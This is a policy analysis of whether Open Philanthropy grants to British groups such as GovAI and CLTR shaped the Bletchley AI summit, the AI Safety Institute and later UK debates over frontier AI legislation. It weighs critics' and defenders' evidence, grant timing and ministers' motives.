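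These are serious safeguards against personal profit, but they do little about the critics' main complaint, because an adviser can hold a one-sided view of AI without owning any shares. The Lords committee addressed this problem more directly when it warned of "groupthink", meaning a dominant view that nobody systematically challenges. It recommended better technical training for officials, more outside criticism, and people assigned to attack proposals before ministers adopt them. The committee was thinking mainly of industry, but the same measures would help with advice from charities. When it asked the minister what his department was doing about the risk, he offered no stronger safeguards.

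The argument over conflicts of interest has since moved towards companies, whose salaries are a more direct financial tie than a grant to someone's laboratory. In 2026 Clifford took a job at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. The House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) complained that Clifford was supposed to champion British start-ups against American dominance.

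### Broader criticism from AI Now and AlgorithmWatch

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in 2025 that concern about existential risk had brought governments closer to the industry. Philanthropists and officials wanted to reduce these risks, but most of the resulting measures were voluntary and relied on the companies' expertise. On this view, a donor who sincerely feared AI could still end up helping the companies that build it. AI Now's examples of companies shaping safety tests, Scale AI and Anthropic, come from agreements with the American safety institute, but the British institute also relied on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models.

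AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, objected to the reasoning behind the funding. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued that a focus on extinction looks neutral because almost everyone opposes extinction, but that it draws attention away from rights, democracy and other things that are harder to count. If a policy has a 1% chance of saving a trillion future lives, its expected value is 0.01 × 1 trillion = 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive, so nothing that helps only the living could match it.

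The objection applies to anyone who decides strictly by that calculation, but Open Philanthropy did not. By Tiratelli's figures, nearly half of the $2.3 billion it had granted by early 2023 went to global health and development, and about $280 million went to AI. Its AI programme may still have neglected present harms, but the funder as a whole did not treat them as unimportant.

Loi and colleagues also described how a donor's money might influence politicians. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of an American senator, Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Loi and colleagues called this a direct channel of influence. The placement allowed Katz to advise Heinrich, but they did not identify anything that Heinrich did differently because of him. GovAI's secondments to DSIT are the nearest British equivalent,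 but less public information is available about them.

Some of these criticisms rely on the same Politico article, published in September 2023, about "Silicon Valley doomers" and Sunak's AI plans, so their agreement, too, is less independent than it looks. Byline Times referred readers to the article for further concerns about ARC. The Lords committee cited it for the view that talk of catastrophe distracts from copyright, bias and reliability, and AI Now cited it for a similar claim.

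### The case for outside expertise

Hogarth gave the fullest British account of why the government needed help. He told the Lords committee that Britain had regulated fertility treatment and embryo research well because universities and public bodies understood the science. In AI, many leading researchers had moved to private companies, which were now "marking their own homework" on safety. The Taskforce had recruited ten people with expertise in frontier AI, some of whom could have earned ten times as much in the private sector.

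Jean Innes, who was about to become chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, backed the Taskforce at the same hearing. Innes had worked in a government department and said it was hard to find people who understood such subjects, especially quickly.

Hogarth was defending the use of public money to hire experts, not charitable grants to think tanks, but his argument also helps the funder's defenders. A ministry that cannot train or afford enough specialists needs outside advice, and the companies with the most expertise have products to sell. GovAI says it exists to help decision-makers, and it has no AI model to sell. A charity's advice may be one-sided, but a ministry that refused it would have become more dependent on the companies. Open Philanthropy's own link to industry, through its $30 million grant to OpenAI, weakens this defence.

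The shortage of experts also supports the critics' case. The House of Lords committee warned that officials without technical knowledge may come to rely on a narrow group of outsiders. Officials who lack expertise are also badly placed to judge whether the advice they receive is balanced.

Defenders add that hardly anyone else would have paid for work on extreme risks before 2023. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff write that the field grew from a small number of private donors. They call it an "elite-led project", in contrast to mass movements such as those on climate change and animal welfare. Other AI policy work in Britain did have funding. The Nuffield Foundation, for example, had set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to study how data and AI affect society. Campos and Schiff also point out that AI ethics had been unusually successful in getting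 governments' attention, and that most official AI strategies discuss it at length. People who worried about bias and accountability therefore had a voice, even if they had little access to the Taskforce and the summit.

The critics could trace much of the money because Open Philanthropy published its grants. The Citizens described Christiano's ties by linking to the "relationship disclosures" section of the funder's own page on the OpenAI grant. Labour for the Long Term, which gave Wes Streeting £30,000 for a policy adviser, was less open and would not name its donors when Tiratelli asked. Lists of grants show who received the money but not what the recipients' staff did inside government.

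Defenders of the funding are right that advice is not control. Ministers could ignore what GovAI and CLTR told them, and the government did not adopt the licensing of frontier models that some researchers at the two organisations had discussed. Critics can accept this because their complaint is about which advisers ministers heard from.

But people with no Open Philanthropy funding had the same fears. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, is a better example than Bengio, whose institute had received an Open Philanthropy grant. Hinton had spent his career at universities and Google, and left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to Computer Weekly, Sunak said before the summit that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it came about. A minister could have heard these fears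 from Hinton without any help from Open Philanthropy, though the government might not have acted on them in the same way or as quickly.

Open Philanthropy's best-known public reply to its critics was to Americans. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed that its money had bought a global publicity campaign to frighten people about AI (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion from a few donors to work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, which leaders across the political spectrum recognised, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them.

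That answers the charge of scaremongering better than it answers the British complaint that one donor pays for research, training and advice together. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration has continued to blame effective altruism for AI "doom", while the administration's opponents call this a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

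### The complaint from pause campaigners

Open Philanthropy has drawn the opposite criticism from some people who fear AI as much as it does. Campaigners for a pause in AI development want the public to press companies and governments, and think the main funders have preferred to cultivate insiders. In 2023 Holly Elmore, an American campaigner, complained that many effective altruist institutions would not fund public advocacy for a pause because they might lose influence with AI companies. Roytburg similarly contrasted groups that call for pauses with Open Philanthropy, which funded technical research, including at OpenAI and Anthropic.

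If the campaigners are right, that counts against Sacks's claim that Open Philanthropy paid to frighten the public and supports the British critics' view that it worked through experts and officials. A preference for insiders would also fit its doubts in 2020 about which AI laws would do more good than harm.

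## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

### Did the money come before the policy?

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute a week before the Bletchley summit ended on 2 November 2023. Most of Open Philanthropy's money for British AI policy groups came after the summit.

| Recipient | Up to the summit | After the summit |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, counting each grant at its original date | $6.1 million | $10.7 million |
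| GovAI, counting the 2024 increases in 2024 | at most $4.6 million | at least $12.2 million |
| CLTR | none listed | $5.1 million, plus up to $4.0 million in matching money |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | none listed | $5.4 million |

The two GovAI rows differ because Open Philanthropy added at least $1.5 million to its May 2023 grant during 2024.

CLTR's only listed grant came nine months after the summit, so the grant cannot have paid for its access to ministers in 2023. CLTR could still have hoped for the money and adjusted its advice to suit a likely donor. But it was already writing about extreme risks in 2021 and 2022, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund was its main backer, so it did not need the prospect of an Open Philanthropy grant to hold those views. That prospect might have affected what it chose to emphasise. CLTR's application and its first emails with Open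 Philanthropy would show when it began to hope for a grant.

GovAI is a harder case because Open Philanthropy had funded it since 2020, but little of the money came before the main decisions. The government announced the Taskforce in April 2023 and the summit in June. By April, Open Philanthropy had awarded GovAI about $3 million, most of it in one grant from December 2021. The May 2023 grant came too late to explain the Taskforce and probably too late to explain the summit. It could have helped pay for GovAI's work in the following months, including its proposal for the summit agenda and its secondments to DSIT. Open Philanthropy's funding could therefore more easily have affected how ministers carried out their plans than whether they acted at all.

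Adding the Future of Humanity Institute's grants would double the total before the summit, but those were mainly for academic training.

The dates also fit the opposite explanation, that Open Philanthropy gave more because Britain had taken up the subject. In the first half of 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI more than it had between 2020 and the summit. Both explanations could be partly true.

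DSIT's secondment agreements would be the most useful evidence on GovAI. They should list each secondee's name, team and start date, and who paid the salary. The critics' case would be considerably stronger if a secondee was drafting options for ministers in spring 2023, but little stronger if the secondee arrived that October to help run the summit.

### Would ministers have acted anyway?

In March 2023 ministers still thought it too early to regulate the models behind chatbots. By June, Sunak had announced a safety summit and put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce. Hogarth had publicly warned against a race to build ever more powerful AI.

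One detailed account of this change comes from GovAI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces British AI regulation from its beginnings and ends by recommending a new regulator. GovAI has a stake in this history, and could overstate its role to gain credit or understate it to avoid looking like a lobby group.

Ritchie and colleagues give most of the credit to other people and events. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by early 2023. In March, Hogarth and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

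The three company heads also met Sunak that month. They discussed how serious the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June. The meeting is the best evidence that ministers would have acted without Open Philanthropy's British grants, because the companies put the idea to him in person only weeks before he adopted it. Neither GovAI nor CLTR is known to have had a similar meeting with him before the announcement.

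Open Philanthropy had some ties to the companies and the campaigners, having funded both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety. But these grants went to American organisations, and the one to OpenAI dated from 2017, so it does little to explain what OpenAI's chief executive told a British prime minister six years later.

Britain also had its own reasons to host a summit. Ritchie and colleagues recall that a House of Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London as early as 2018. The committee wanted to discuss the ethical use of AI and thought that talk of superintelligent machines was out of touch with reality. *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill's commentary for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, added two later motives: Britain wanted to offer a flexible alternative to European Union rules after Brexit, and the effort put into the summit suggested that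 the prime minister was thinking about his legacy. These motives help to explain why Britain wanted a summit, but not why it chose extreme risks as the subject.

Other governments were also acting on AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament added general-purpose AI to its draft law, and that autumn President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful new systems to report their training runs and safety tests. These moves probably had a shared cause, most obviously ChatGPT. Britain put £100 million into its institute, far more than Europe or the United States put into their equivalents. Ministers would probably have done something about AI safety without GovAI, but they might have found it harder to build an expert institute so quickly, because fewer trained people may have been available.

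GovAI may also have influenced the government's vocabulary. Ritchie and colleagues cite *Frontier AI Regulation*, which Anderljung co-wrote, when they describe how "frontier AI" became a common term. The government then used the term when it renamed the Taskforce. But *Frontier AI Regulation* applied the term to models that might have dangerous capabilities, whereas the government's definition for the summit depended on how capable and general a model was. The companies also used "frontier" in the name of their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

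The best test of these explanations would be the written advice officials gave ministers between the March white paper and the June announcement. If officials with ties to GovAI were proposing a summit on extreme risks before the company heads met Sunak, the critics' case would be much stronger. The minutes of that meeting would also help.

### The companies' access and the later jobs

The companies had reached Sunak before he became prime minister. In summer 2022 Reid Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford an early version of ChatGPT. Clarke (2025) reports in *Matt Clifford*, a profile in The Observer, that Clifford had just become chair of the research funder ARIA and used his contacts there to arrange a meeting between Sunak and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Sources told Clarke that Sunak did not immediately grasp the technology's importance. The meeting still gave OpenAI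 access to Sunak through an adviser whose reported ties were to technology companies, not to Open Philanthropy.

Two of the people most responsible for the summit later joined Anthropic. Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser and told the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' jobs, that the payments would go to a charity he had founded with his wife. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that he met Anthropic once while he was prime minister, at the roundtable of 24 May 2023, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended.

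The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward for decisions Sunak had made in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision of his that was specific to Anthropic, and the government's agreements with the company came after he left. But ACOBA noted that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting a company like Anthropic. It barred him from lobbying the British government on Anthropic's behalf until July 2026, two years after he left office.

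Clifford became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs. According to openDemocracy, he gave up his plan to remain chair of ARIA after a backlash, but said he would stay as interim chair for another six months. Tom Darling, who wrote the article and runs a campaign group critical of the big technology companies, objected that Clifford would still see confidential information about British start-ups that Anthropic might want to buy.

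These jobs show that the companies can offer policymakers senior posts as well as advice and meetings, but they are not evidence that either man favoured Anthropic in 2023. Charities such as GovAI can also offer jobs and secondments, but the critics have found no charity post comparable to Sunak's or Clifford's. It therefore makes sense to measure the companies' influence on the summit first, and then what GovAI and CLTR added.

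### Did extreme risks displace present harms?

The UK government's summit paper, *Frontier AI*, only partly supports the critics. It divides the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of human control. The section on societal harms covers false information, lost jobs and bias, including why deleting race and gender from training data rarely prevents discrimination. A model can often infer them from names and addresses.

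Officials did not treat catastrophe as certain either. They reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, and that some believed the subject distracted from present harms. The Citizens had traced Christiano's ties to Open Philanthropy, and he was one of the outside reviewers, but so was Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for challenging exaggerated claims about AI.

The paper's scope is more open to criticism. It covered highly capable general-purpose models and excluded powerful systems built for narrower tasks, although many of the algorithms that already affect people's lives are narrow. On the first day of the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, described an older person who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". Software of that kind could easily have fallen outside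 the British definition.

The agenda leaned further towards the dangers of advanced models. Delegates discussed misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI" and the effects of AI on society, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Only the last of these dealt mainly with problems such as bias and unemployment. The critics were right that they had little access. Most of the civil society groups that had come to London for the summit had no invitation to Bletchley, so they met at the British Library. But CSIS reports that delegates did not think existing systems posed an existential risk, so they were less alarmed than some of the criticism implied.

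AISI's work has leaned the same way. Its original mandate was to prevent Britain and humanity from being surprised by sudden advances in AI. Only one of the Taskforce's 11 early partners, the Collective Intelligence Project, had a publicly stated role in testing the social effects of models. AISI's best-known recent work concerns security. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that in 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, which it used to look for vulnerabilities. Cavanaugh was a GovAI fellow at the time, and the article praises AISI warmly.

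Some of that security work now concerns harms that have already happened. In 2023 officials described AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own as a future possibility. By October 2026, AI agents had reportedly attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). This supports the early attention to misuse, but not necessarily to extinction.

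Legislation has addressed present harms more than extreme risks. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in the year of the summit. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), the AI minister, Narayan, listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and the announcement of a social media ban for under-16s. Britain still had no legal framework for the safety of frontier AI in November 2026, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee.

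The government therefore set up a new institute and held a summit on extreme risks without stopping action on present harms. The institute and summit may still have taken money or skilled staff that could have gone to other work. Checking this would require AISI's spending by research area since 2023 and the budgets of the regulators that handle discrimination and data protection. The critics would have good evidence if a regulator lost staff to AISI, or failed to get money for work on bias because ministers preferred to spend it on frontier AI.

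### Did the influence last?

Labour's manifesto promised binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful models, which went further than anything Sunak had done. After coming to power in July 2024, the new government repeated the aim in its first King's Speech, which sets out planned legislation, but did not commit to a bill in that parliamentary session.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing overseas investment, especially from America. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, wanted AI to speed up economic growth and improve public services. The government asked Clifford to find ways to do this, and accepted nearly all 50 recommendations in his January 2025 plan. Starmer wrote in the introduction that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

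Ritchie and colleagues think the government may have changed "Safety" to "Security" in AISI's name the following month to match the language of its American allies after Donald Trump's election, and say the institute's basic aims did not change. GovAI had organised a conference with AISI in November 2024, so it is not a neutral judge of the institute. But the later work on cyberattacks and pre-release testing fits the original mandate.

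GovAI proposed a regulator with enforcement powers, rather than only an institute. The regulator might cover any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that officials would revise as the technology changed. Developers would have to keep risks within tolerable limits, protect their models from theft and give the regulator relevant information. CLTR had also warned in 2024 that moving too slowly was dangerous. By December 2026 the government had not created the regulator.

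Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, had hinted at stronger enforcement and less "tech boosterism", but his approach in office has arguably been "scattered" (Kirkwood, 2026, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Kirkwood also describes American pressure on Britain over digital taxes and online safety rules. That pressure gives ministers another reason to hesitate over laws that would mainly affect American companies.

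The government's statements about legislation that autumn were mixed. At Labour's conference, Narayan said that British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese reports that John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told *Tech Policy Press* that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material is more likely to face a civil lawsuit than a criminal charge. On 12 October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The plans the government announced around then included small changes to existing laws and new arrangements for responding to incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

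MPs wanted much more. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the British system. For example, the government had no statutory right to examine models and no power to stop a release, and companies had no duty to report incidents. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it was not a regulator and depended on companies' voluntary cooperation.

AISI still had the prime minister's attention. On 30 November Burnham read MPs part of a letter in which AISI's directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models. They wrote that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build more capable AI with no human involvement. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the transcript. Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister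 Andy Burnham*, 2026). That is close to the concern about loss of control at Bletchley three years earlier.

A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He told the BBC that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain, and that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026) adds in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American models if there were a new regulator. On the same BBC programme, Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of CLTR and an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training.

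The idea that governments should test advanced models has lasted through three prime ministers. But the government has not adopted the binding rules that GovAI and CLTR wanted, and AISI's voluntary access to models has become an argument against such rules. GovAI had anticipated part of this difficulty, warning that companies might leave a market as small as Britain's if its rules were stricter than those elsewhere. The lack of binding rules makes it hard to credit the funded groups with control over policy, though they may have helped keep ministers' attention on the subject.

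The drafts of Labour's promised bill, and the advice ministers relied on when they delayed it, would make it easier to judge the organisations' influence after 2024. These documents might show whether GovAI or CLTR helped write the proposals, and how much weight ministers gave to the companies, the growth agenda and the American government in that decision.
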